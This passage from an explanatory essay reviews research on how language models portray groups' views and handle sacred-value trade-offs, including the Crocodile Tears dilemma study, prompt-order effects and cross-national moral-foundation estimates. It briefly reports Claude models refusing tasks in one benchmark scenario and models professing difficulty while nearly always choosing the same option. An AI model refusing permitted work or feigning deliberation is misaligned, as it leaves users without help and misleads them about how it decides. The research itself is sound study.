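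Later training may do more to narrow a model's answers. Reward is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer, so an answer that raters only slightly prefer can displace every alternative. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same models before and after this training, and found that it cut the variation in their estimates by a factor of about ten and generally made them less accurate on average. *More Is Not More* (2026) likewise lists preference training and the formatting of chat prompts among the causes of narrow opinions. However, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was also flat in the 2023 experiment, even though its makers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. It had learned from answers that another model wrote, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

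Wang and colleagues limit their claims to models trained to predict online text. They do not address methods such as using human feedback in the first stage of training, or collecting new text labelled with its writers' identities. They also say that newer models cannot easily escape the problems if the training stays the same. That seems plausible for misportrayal, but if flattening comes mostly from preference training, developers could reduce it without changing what people write online.

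The third problem, essentialising, comes from the request itself. A prompt that gives only an identity can lead the model to explain everything by that identity. GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey girl!" when prompted to be a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted to be a White man. Wang and colleagues found that companies looking for a range of ideas don't need such prompts, because prompts based on invented personas with cats and favourite meals, or even on star signs, produced at least as wide a range as those based on race, gender, age or disability. The burial ground is different because the families' ancestry is part of their claim. But a member of the families may also dislike the road because it will flood her garden, and a model told only about her ancestry would be unlikely to mention the flooding.

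### Names and temperature

Identity labels may lead a model to produce text about a group, while names might lead it to produce text by the group's members, because names often appear next to what people write. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. For Black men and women, using names instead of identity labels usually brought the answers closer to members' own, though there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. White names helped less. The researchers also changed the rest of the prompt, telling the model to speak "exactly like" the named person, so the names may not explain all of the improvement.

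Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied the wording more systematically in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using five newer open models. When the prompt labelled the group explicitly, the text for Black personas often mentioned resilience, and the text for other non-White personas often mentioned heritage. Such words were rarer when the prompt used a surname instead of a label, or when it presented the identity as an answer in an interview instead of an instruction. On survey questions, the interview format brought the best of the models somewhat closer to real opinions, but surnames alone made no visible difference. Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model produced a persona of a history enthusiast from Paris.

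Names can't help the groups that models misportrayed most consistently, because a surname doesn't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision. It also doesn't show whose grandparents are buried in a particular field. A name may also reduce clichés by making identity less influential in the model's response, which would improve a restaurant review but would be a loss in a dispute about ancestors.

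The remedy tried for flattening was to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses unlikely words. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, raising it to 1.4 changes these to about 83% and 17%. GPT-4's answers became more varied at higher temperatures, but at 1.4 they turned into gibberish. Only the measure of unusual wording reached the human level, because gibberish counts as unusual wording. A higher temperature makes all unlikely words more common, whether they express a minority's opinion or are meaningless.

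### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with members and outsiders on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have tested parts of the argument.

The most informative test is Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then had the model predict each person's answers to 150 questions from a long-running national survey, with different information about the person:

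| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A very capable model, then, could infer almost nothing about an individual from demographic details beyond what most people think. It could infer much more from people's own words. Using those words also made its answers more varied, closing 57% of the gap in variety between the demographic simulations and real people, though some flattening remained. These results support the critics' suspicion of identity labels more than their doubts about models. The planner would still have to interview the families first, so a model would save her little work.

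Identity labels can have even less effect on opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's survey answers by less than 2% of their error, and that race had the least effect of any attribute. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in free text, where models exaggerated the differences between identities. Both could be true if a label changes a persona's vocabulary more than its opinions. That would be bad for the county, because the planner would read paragraphs full of ancestors and heritage that expressed roughly the same view of the road as anyone else's.

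Where labels do have an effect, different models can err in different ways. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had simulated Republicans and Democrats answer questions about the parties after reading a briefing. GPT-5.1 erred in one direction on questions about the opposing party and in the other direction on questions about the persona's own party. Gemini showed the reverse pattern. The paper concludes that both models followed stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing.

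Cruder essentialising seems uncommon when nobody asks a model to play a role. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) examined replies to people who wrote about suicidal thoughts and mentioned their identity. Across six models, about 2% of the replies to Black writers attributed the distress to their being Black, with rates of 5.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 6.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Another model judged the replies. Even small percentages matter when people are writing about suicidal thoughts.

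A model can also sound like a member without being accurate. *InsideOut* (2025) had five models write interview scripts set in ten cultures. The models overwhelmingly wrote as insiders about the United States, where only 6.5% of GPT-4o's scripts took an outsider's view, but did so much less for other cultures. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) found that an insider's stance tended to go with human touches such as empathy, based on about 1.1 million answers from three open models. They measured stance, not correctness. Training a model to write "we" about the families would improve its score on such a measure but make the problem of authority worse.

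### Estimating a group's view

Amin and colleagues defend models on a different task, estimating what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. They compared estimates from people and models with the judgements of at least 50 group members per comment. A single estimate from a model was usually more accurate than one from a person, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' direct judgements.

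A model can estimate a group's views more accurately than one member's opinion does, because a single opinion is a poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's verdict counts as an estimate of either 0% or 100%, and its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A model that guesses 80% has a squared error of only 0.04, and it would take the average of six members' verdicts to do as well. But a member who gives her own opinion is the authority on what she thinks, and she isn't trying to estimate a percentage.

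The models did worse as groups became smaller or more specific. People were better than most models at identifying comments that men and non-binary people judge differently. Amin and colleagues say the results may not carry over to moral and political judgements, and that some decisions need the affected people to take part, however good the estimates are. The descendants of people buried in one burial ground are a very small group with a moral claim, so both warnings apply to them.

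There is even less evidence about sacred values themselves. The 2023 experiment included no questions about what people would refuse to trade. Abortion was one of seven possible political topics, but the researchers gave each group the two topics on which identity best predicted opinion, and abortion was never one of them. They also studied no religious groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model that misdescribes blind people's views on immigration will also misdescribe what a congregation holds sacred, though that is reasonable to expect.

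### Human spokespeople simplify too

Defenders of models can reply that the county already hears only from whoever chairs the families' association, not from the families themselves. She may well say that "we" will never accept the road even if a third of the members would settle for a respectful reburial. In Atran's interviews, the deputy chairman of Hamas likewise sounded more absolute about payment than other senior figures in the movement. Spokespeople have a reason to understate disagreement within their groups, because a group that appears united has a stronger negotiating position. That incentive doesn't apply to a model, which could describe the minority's view in full.

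Members also disagree about who speaks for them, and outsiders often choose badly. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others treat as spokespersons even though neither they nor the group accept the role. Sometimes these people can't get out of the role even by protesting. An office that asks its only Muslim employee what Muslims think puts her in this position. So a member of a group can lack the authority to speak for it, just as a model does.

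But groups can grant that authority. Townsend and Lupin note that someone can acquire it simply by taking on the role without anyone objecting. Silence only counts as acceptance when people have had a chance to object, though, and the families don't know about the model the planner used. The families can also vote out a chair who misrepresents them, and she has to go on living among them. If she agrees to a reburial, the county can hold her to the agreement. If the families asked a model to draft their letter and then corrected and signed it, the letter would have their authority.

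The planner could still use the model before the consultation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that policymakers might use simulated perspectives to identify who is likely to experience a proposal differently and to anticipate objections. It warns that role-play is not lived experience, and that people would have to check whether a simulation reproduces a group's trade-offs and internal disagreements. The model might prompt the planner to ask about reburial, the oldest graves and the golf course. She would then put those questions to the families, including those who don't belong to the association.

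## How language models choose when sacred values are at stake

If the planner asks the model which route the county should take, instead of what the families think, the model has to decide how the burial ground should affect its recommendation. Experiments can test what models recommend in such cases. In one experiment, reported in *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave language models the dilemmas that students in Zurich had answered in 2008.

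### The Zurich dilemmas, put to four models

In April 2025, researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90b, treating the models as they would human participants. Each model answered the questions 15 times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 60 runs. Every run included one taboo, one tragic and one routine trade-off, all from one of two sets chosen at random.

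In one tragic dilemma, the model answered as the head of a company criticized for conditions in a Chinese factory. The company could afford to make the work safer or to reduce pollution, but not both. The other tragic dilemma was the Zurich students' choice between flood protection and training for unemployed teenagers. The taboo dilemmas set safety or flood protection against something ordinary, such as higher production. The routine dilemma was a choice between a better-paid job and a shorter commute.

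After reading about each option, the model answered five questions about how sacred it was, for example whether it was something people should not sacrifice whatever the benefits. Next it marked its choice on a scale from 1 (clearly the first option) to 7 (clearly the second), with 4 as the midpoint. Five more questions measured how difficult the choice was. The averages for difficulty, also out of 7, were as follows:

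| Model | Taboo | Routine | Tragic | Runs with the human order of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.06 | 5.61 | 4.60 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5.20 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 4.88 | 5.37 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 1.60 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 of 15 |
| All four | 2.30 | 4.93 | 4.69 | 24 of 60 |

All four models rated the taboo dilemmas easiest, as the students had, but the models did so by a much wider margin. The students also found tragic choices harder than routine ones, which is the human order counted in the last column. The models' overall averages for tragic and routine choices did not differ significantly. Claude was the exception and rated choosing between two jobs significantly harder than choosing between two sacred values. GPT-4o usually followed the human order, so a general statement about how "AI" rates such dilemmas would hide a large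 difference between it and Claude.

The choices were more uniform than the ratings:

| Type of trade-off | Favoured option 1 | Midpoint | Favoured option 2 | Average choice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Tragic | 52 | 6 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Routine | 26 | 31 | 3 | 3.45 |

The models chose the sacred option in every run of the taboo dilemma. In about half the runs of the routine dilemma, they chose neither job. Surprisingly, they favoured worker safety or flood protection in 52 of the 60 runs of the tragic dilemmas, although they had rated these choices about as hard as the routine one.

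The models express concern for both values but nearly always favour the same one, which Hubbard and colleagues call shedding crocodile tears. In a person, this would be a sign of duplicity. In Ash Center's *Crocodile tears, Can the ethical-moral intelligence of AI models be trusted?*, Hubbard attributes this pattern to a "hidden hierarchy of values". The paper suggests that this hierarchy puts direct threats to human safety above slower harms, such as pollution or unemployment. If so, the models may not be treating these dilemmas as tragic.

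Some summaries of the study are inaccurate. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* claims that the models always chose human safety and that people find taboo trade-offs the hardest, which is the opposite of the Zurich result. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* says the models preferred worker safety to vocational training, but the dilemma involving vocational training was about floods.

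### Fifteen runs are not fifteen people

Hubbard and colleagues contrast the models' uniformity with human participants, who they say choose more or less at random in tragic and routine trade-offs. But the Zurich students were different people, so a split among 15 of them shows that people disagree, and each of them could still have a settled view. If one student could answer the flood dilemma 15 times, forgetting it each time, and she thought flooding slightly more urgent than unemployment, she might well choose flood protection every time and find the choice hard every time.

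Fifteen runs of one model are repeated answers from the same source, so they show only that this model leans one way. As evidence of how models in general lean, the study has a sample size of four, not 60. If each model's side were chosen by coin toss, all four would agree one time in eight. The four models were also trained on much of the same kind of text, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between four independent sources.

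The claim about people is also only partly right. The Zurich researchers published the averages of the students' choices but did not analyse which options they chose. In the second experiment, which used the same tragic dilemmas, the choices averaged 3.96 and 3.93, very close to the midpoint, and the answers were widely spread. In the routine dilemma, however, the students leaned towards the better-paid job, with an average of 2.74. In the first experiment, students chose between safer work and saving the jobs of a third of the workforce. They leaned towards safety, with an average of 2.79, about as far as the models leaned in their tragic dilemmas. People sometimes favour one side of a tragic trade-off, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily missing the conflict.

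The models' leaning was also weaker than the count of 52 out of 60 suggests, because the count includes slight preferences (an answer of 3) along with firm choices (1 or 2). On average, the models were 2.5 points from the midpoint in the taboo dilemmas and about 1.4 points from it in the tragic ones. Claude's tragic choices averaged 2.40 and varied so little that nearly all of them must have been a 2 or a 3. Someone can call a decision hard and then mark a 3 without contradicting herself, and a doctor can always treat the most urgent patient first and still hate to leave the others waiting.

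The word "tears" implies that the difficulty ratings report something like a feeling. One of the five questions asks whether the respondent would need more time to decide, which has no obvious meaning for a program that answers in seconds. The ratings more likely reflect how people write about such choices. If so, the models described the dilemmas fairly well, and the doubt is about how they then decided.

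The uniformity of a model's answers matters to people who ask it for advice, even if no deception is involved. If a thousand village councils each asked a neighbour whether to spend their money on flood protection or on teenagers, they would get a mixture of answers, but if they all asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all would get the same recommendation and a remark about how difficult the question is. They would have no way of knowing that the other councils had received the same advice.

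### Whether the first option had an advantage

Option 1 was the favoured answer in every dilemma in the study. It was the sacred option in the taboo dilemmas, and safety or flood protection in the tragic ones. Even in the routine dilemma, which involved no sacred value, option 1 was favoured in 26 runs and option 2 in only 3. A tendency to pick the first option could explain much of this pattern.

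In the second Zurich experiment, the researchers randomized the order of the options. Hubbard and colleagues followed the Zurich method in other respects, but they do not report whether they varied the order. If they varied it, "option 1" is just their label for safety and the objection fails.

A language model's choice in a moral dilemma can depend strongly on how the options are labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in 50,000 generated scenarios. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", the small model Llama 2 almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed, although the scenarios were the same.

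They also found a fault in how the earlier study had generated its scenarios. "Case 1" was the choice that saved more people in three-quarters of the scenarios about the number of lives, and the choice that saved pets rather than humans in three-quarters of the scenarios about species. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor saving more lives and to prefer pets to people.

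Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an openly published model, picked "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios. Larger models had steadier preferences, but small changes in wording still affected them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, the answers changed as follows:

- 11% changed when only the punctuation separating parts of the prompt changed;
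- 19% changed when the two scenarios swapped places;
- 20% changed when the labels became "(A)" and "(B)";
- 37% changed when the scenarios kept their places but swapped labels.

A model that chose at random between two options would change about half its answers. Some answers would have changed even without rewording, because the researchers' settings allowed some randomness. The figure for punctuation suggests that this randomness accounts for at most 11 percentage points.

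The models did much better on scenarios without a dilemma, and their accuracy stayed high however the researchers worded the question. This is consistent with wording mattering mostly when a model has no strong preference. The objection about order therefore probably doesn't apply to the 60 out of 60 in the taboo dilemmas, but it may apply to the 52 out of 60 in the tragic ones.

The averages for each model allow a partial check. A general habit of picking the first option should show up in the routine dilemma as well:

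| Model | Average tragic choice | Average routine choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 2.60 | 3.13 |

Claude and DeepSeek stayed at or near the midpoint when choosing a job, so a general habit of picking the first option does not easily explain why they favoured safety. GPT-4o leaned towards the first option almost equally in both dilemmas. In the job dilemma, it may have favoured higher pay, as the Zurich students did, or whichever option came first. Oh and Demberg found that such habits differed in direction. GPT-4, for example, picked "Case 2" about 59% of the time and "Case 1" about 33%. It would therefore be something of a coincidence if four models from four developers all favoured the first position. Order probably did not create the result, though it may have exaggerated it, especially for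 GPT-4o.

A more serious weakness is that there were only two tragic dilemmas, and both set a physical danger against a slower harm. The models' choices could reflect a rule that puts safety first, a preference for urgent problems, or a judgement that these particular floods and factories were worse than the alternatives. Hubbard and colleagues also had the data to check whether the dilemmas were tragic for the models, since the models rated how sacred each option was in every run. The Zurich students had rated worker safety and environmental protection almost equally sacred, at 5.49 and 5.41, but the working paper does not report the models' averages. If the models rated safety much higher, they faced something closer to a taboo trade-off and had good reason to choose as they did.

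### Advice to do nothing

The wording of a question can also push a model towards leaving things as they are. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared a range of models with three samples of people. The first sample, 285 people representative of the United States, answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than these people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction to action, in dilemmas that set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule.

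A second experiment, with 474 people, found the same bias. Most of the models also had a bias toward answering "no", which people did not share, so the models' advice depended on how the question was worded. If a county official asked such a model "Should we move the graves?" and a colleague asked "Should we leave the graves where they are?", it could answer no to both. The first official would conclude that the model favored leaving the graves, and the second that it favored moving them.

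Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, AI moral advice may sound thoughtful even though irrelevant features of the question have shaped it.

Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is easy to mistake for respect for a sacred value. Baron described sacred values as absolute rules about actions, and many of them forbid something, such as digging up the dead. A model that advises a county to leave a burial ground alone may be treating the site as sacred, or it may just favour doing nothing. A case in which protecting the site required action would help distinguish the two. Suppose a river were eroding the burial ground and the county could save it by building a wall for $2 million. The families of the dead would want the wall, but a model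 with only a bias towards inaction would be more likely to advise against it than a model that treated the site as sacred.

These biases cannot explain the choices in *Crocodile Tears*, because both options were investments and neither was phrased as a yes-or-no question. They are more relevant to how people use chatbots, since people seeking advice often ask whether to do a particular thing.

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They concluded that the biases probably come from that training. This kind of comparison is needed to resolve the dispute about preference training, but this one does not settle it, because chatbot training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from raters' choices, and because the biases concern action and wording, whereas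 the critics' claim is about pricing. Still, the result shows that later training can change how a model handles moral questions in ways its developers presumably did not intend.

### Moral worth and market price

Critics fear that a model will treat moral worth as a kind of price. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested a similar concern in *Value Entanglement* by examining whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic value.

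For one study, researchers wrote 68 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. Two groups of 67 people rated the sentences, one for morality and the other for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Seven models rated the same sentences for both qualities. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop an average of −3.77 for grammar. It gave a sentence about paying for clean water with one's retirement savings 9.29.

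Another 68 sentences placed an object with a known retail price in a moral scene. A nurse might wear a $25 or a $7,500 watch while the narrator donates a kidney, for example, or a clock might stand beside someone selling fake medicine. The models had to rate the value of the object, for which the moral scene is irrelevant. The table shows how closely each model's ratings followed the real prices, and how closely they followed the morality of the scene:

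| Model | Correlation with real price | Correlation with morality of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.00 |

When Qwen rated the objects without a scene, its ratings correlated with their real prices at 0.78. In a scene, however, it tended to rate an object as more valuable when the narrator was doing something good.

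Moral judgements influenced the price ratings, but an object's price had little effect on the moral ratings, which stayed close to human ones in all the models. The critics fear nearly the reverse. A model with Qwen's fault might misjudge the market value of the land under the burial ground because people hold it sacred, but the experiment gives no sign that it would assign the graves less moral weight because the land was cheap.

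Cho and colleagues then looked inside the three open models. They compared the internal activity that morally good and bad sentences produced, and took the average difference as the model's direction for morality. When they removed or reversed this direction while Qwen was rating prices, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral information had been interfering with the ratings. They also found moral and economic value mixed together in versions of the models that had only learned to predict text. This problem therefore starts before any answers are rated, unlike the biases that Cheung and colleagues traced to later training.

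The newer commercial models did not confuse different kinds of value in their ratings. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of only 0.07. Since Claude distinguished between kinds of value in this test but still made nearly uniform choices in the tragic dilemmas, a general confusion between them is unlikely to explain those choices.

Treating something as sacred requires separating its moral value from its economic value, but that isn't enough. An auctioneer can distinguish what a war medal means to a widow from the price it will fetch, and still sell it. In the experiment, models rated the two kinds of value separately but never had to choose between them.

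### What the usual tests leave out

Tests of moral reasoning often measure only which option a model picks. When Oh and Demberg repeated the earlier self-driving car study, about a fifth of Llama 2's answers did not clearly pick either case, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. In these answers, the model typically wrote that it could not choose because both cases involved people dying. Oh and Demberg call this a good response in principle, but in one version of their prompt they tried to discourage it by telling the models never to begin an answer with "I". When a test forces an answer, a model cannot get credit for leaving a tragic choice to a person.

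MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for testing models, looks at the reasoning as well as the answer. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, more than 50 experts in moral philosophy wrote between 20 and 49 criteria for each dilemma. The criteria cover five questions:

- whether the model noticed the relevant considerations and the people affected;
- whether it reasoned systematically;
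- whether it brought the competing values together logically;
- whether it found a way forward;
- whether it avoided recommending harm.

This would penalize a model that recommended flood protection without mentioning the teenagers. But a model could do well on all five questions and still treat the burial ground as a large budget item. It could name the families, consider their attachment to the site, weigh that attachment carefully against the cost of the detour and propose generous compensation. None of the five questions, as the article describes them, is about whether the people who hold a value would accept having it weighed at all.

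Other tests sort answers by moral theory. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes one such test, Philosophy Bench, which gives models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI 100 everyday scenarios and scores whether they favour duties or outcomes. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers by majority vote, so the judges included models from three of the four companies being tested.

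These models are much newer than the four in *Crocodile Tears*, which Kidd himself calls "now outdated" in the article from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. They disagree, so current models may not all give the same answer to a tragic dilemma. But the contrast between duties and outcomes is different from the contrast between sacred and ordinary values. A duty can be ordinary, like keeping a lunch appointment, which most people would break for a good enough reason. The families would not trade the survival of a burial ground for anything, even though it is an outcome.

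The taboo dilemmas in *Crocodile Tears* address sacred values directly, but, as with the Zurich students, a model that simply weighed the options could also have chosen the sacred one every time. To test whether a model rules out such trade-offs altogether, researchers would have to raise the price of protecting the sacred value. They could ask about the burial ground with a detour costing $4 million, $11 million and $1 billion, and see whether the recommendation changes. They could also replace the burial ground with a single grave that matters a great deal to one family and to nobody else. A model that only weighs harms should stop recommending the detour at a much lower price for the single grave than for the burial ground.

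The questionnaire may also have revealed what the test was about, because before each choice the models had answered questions about whether the options were things that people should never sacrifice. To avoid this, researchers could put the ratings and the choice in separate conversations. A planner who wants the cheapest road is unlikely to begin by asking how sacred the land is. She may paste in a table of land parcels that lists the burial ground between a car park and a warehouse. A useful test would record whether the model mentions the graves before it recommends a route.

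Hubbard and colleagues want developers to make models explain how they weigh the values in a dilemma. They also suggest a simpler remedy, in which the model warns users that a question is morally ambiguous and gives no recommendation. In the flood dilemma, this would stop a thousand councils from receiving the same advice. But it would be a poor response to a taboo trade-off. If a manager asks whether to cut safety spending to increase profits, a warning that the matter is ambiguous would suggest that workers' lives are open to negotiation. The remedy therefore works only if the model can tell taboo trade-offs from tragic ones. Models may be able to do this, since all four rated the tragic dilemmas much harder than the taboo ones.

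They also propose that a model could first ask users about their values and use them in its answer. That suits someone deciding something about her own life. At the county, however, the user is the planner, and a model that carefully followed her values could recommend the road through the graves without any information about what the families hold sacred.

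## How accurately models describe what groups hold moral

A planner who doesn't know what the families hold sacred may ask a model. The county could check the answer only by talking to the families, because no survey covers so small a group. For nations, political camps and religions, researchers can compare a model's description with survey responses. These comparisons show three kinds of error: models make groups look more alike than they are (compression), make them look more different than they are (exaggeration), or leave out a value altogether (omission). Most of the studies measure average attitudes, which are a poor guide to what people refuse to trade.

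### Six moral foundations

Many of the comparisons use moral foundations, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into types. The current questionnaire covers six:

- care, or compassion for people who suffer;
- equality;
- proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned;
- loyalty to one's own group;
- authority, meaning respect for traditions and legitimate leaders;
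- purity, a concern with sanctity and with avoiding degradation.

People rate how far they agree with several statements about each foundation, usually on a five-point scale, and researchers average the ratings. One purity statement quoted in La Nación's *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales* compares the human body to a temple with something sacred inside. Another is about being bothered when people swear as if it didn't matter.

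A purity score doesn't measure whether someone holds a value sacred. A libertarian may refuse to trade individual autonomy for anything and still care little about purity, while someone who finds swearing impure might put up with it all day for $50. The purity score also combines different concerns. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) analysed answers from 11,496 people to the older, five-foundation questionnaire and found that the five foundations did not fit the data well. Purity split into purity and sanctity, and loyalty split into loyalty to clan and to country. The families at the burial ground might score high on sanctity and loyalty to clan but about average on everything else, so a five-foundation summary could make them look ordinary.

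### Estimates for 48 countries

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. They concluded that the models described Western societies more accurately than others and stereotyped non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East.

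Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers adjusted the survey answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, repeating each question ten times and collecting 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

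For each country, the researchers therefore had six survey averages, h_1 to h_6, and six estimates from a model, e_1 to e_6. They measured the overall error as the Euclidean distance between the two,

d = √[(e_1 − h_1)² + (e_2 − h_2)² + … + (e_6 − h_6)²].

Suppose a model rates a country half a point too high on care and half a point too low on purity, and gets the rest right. The distance between the model's ratings and the country's scores is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. It would be the same if the model had rated care half a point too low and purity half a point too high, so the distance measures the size of the error but not its direction.

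The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and underestimate equality and purity in most nations, particularly in less Westernized regions. Across all six foundations combined, they overstated the moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia and understated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, had a slightly larger sample of 93,198 and put more emphasis on errors for particular values, especially the overestimation of care and underestimation of purity. It reported the same contrast between countries, but more cautiously.

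The low estimates for purity are this study's closest evidence on sacred values. A model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about sanctity may also underestimate how many would object to moving a grave, though the researchers did not test this.

The researchers checked whether the language of the questions could explain the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and gave both the people and the models translated questions in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers also tried a different theory, morality as cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. They found the same pattern in data from 63 countries in 29 languages, so the problems with the purity scale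 are unlikely to explain the result.

People's habits in answering questionnaires are harder to rule out. Zakharin and Bates found that answers partly reflect a general tendency to agree with statements. If people in one country choose "strongly agree" more readily than people in another, they will seem more concerned about everything under either theory. A model that didn't account for this habit would underestimate their scores without necessarily misrepresenting their morals. But the habit can't explain the whole result, because it would raise scores on care and purity alike, while the models' errors differed across foundations.

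People in the human sample answered the main survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. The smaller translated surveys and the statistical adjustment only partly correct for this.

Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that models may do better in countries with more press freedom, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. That fits the suspicion that a model describes a group badly when its members wrote little of the training text. Atari also suspects that some of the errors come from the later training that makes chatbots polite, in which many of the raters are Western. In La Nación, the researchers say that no explanation, including the one about training data, has been tested directly. They also say that they questioned the GPT models in 2024 and that it isn't yet clear whether newer models make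 the same errors.

Describing a country's moral values is a different task for a model from answering the questionnaire with no country named. *AI Psychometrics* reports that earlier models, in their own answers, emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. A model can therefore rate purity highly in its own answers but too low when answering for Moroccans. Aksoy (2024) tested four models on the same six foundations in eight languages to see whether the models reflected local values or imposed those dominant in English. This kind of test relies on language alone to indicate culture, and languages such as Spanish and Arabic are weak cues because each is spoken in many countries.

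### The right order and the wrong distances

Other research seems to find models much more accurate. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys, the World Values Survey (55 countries and 19 topics) and a Pew survey (39 countries and 8 topics). The best models' scores correlated closely with people's answers. The correlation was clearly weaker for non-Western regions than for Western ones, which agrees with Zewail and colleagues, but the overall results suggest that models describe people's views roughly correctly.

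Both results can be true, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. In this invented example, a survey finds the following purity scores in five countries, and four models estimate them.

| Country | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
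| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with survey | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average error | | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Model 1 compresses the differences between countries, so that A and E are 0.4 points apart instead of 2. Model 2 gets the differences right but underestimates every country's concern with purity by one point. Model 3 exaggerates the differences and puts A and E at opposite ends of the scale. All three correlate perfectly with the survey because they put the countries in the right order and space them evenly. Model 4 has the lowest correlation because it puts two pairs of countries in the wrong order, yet its estimates are the closest on average.

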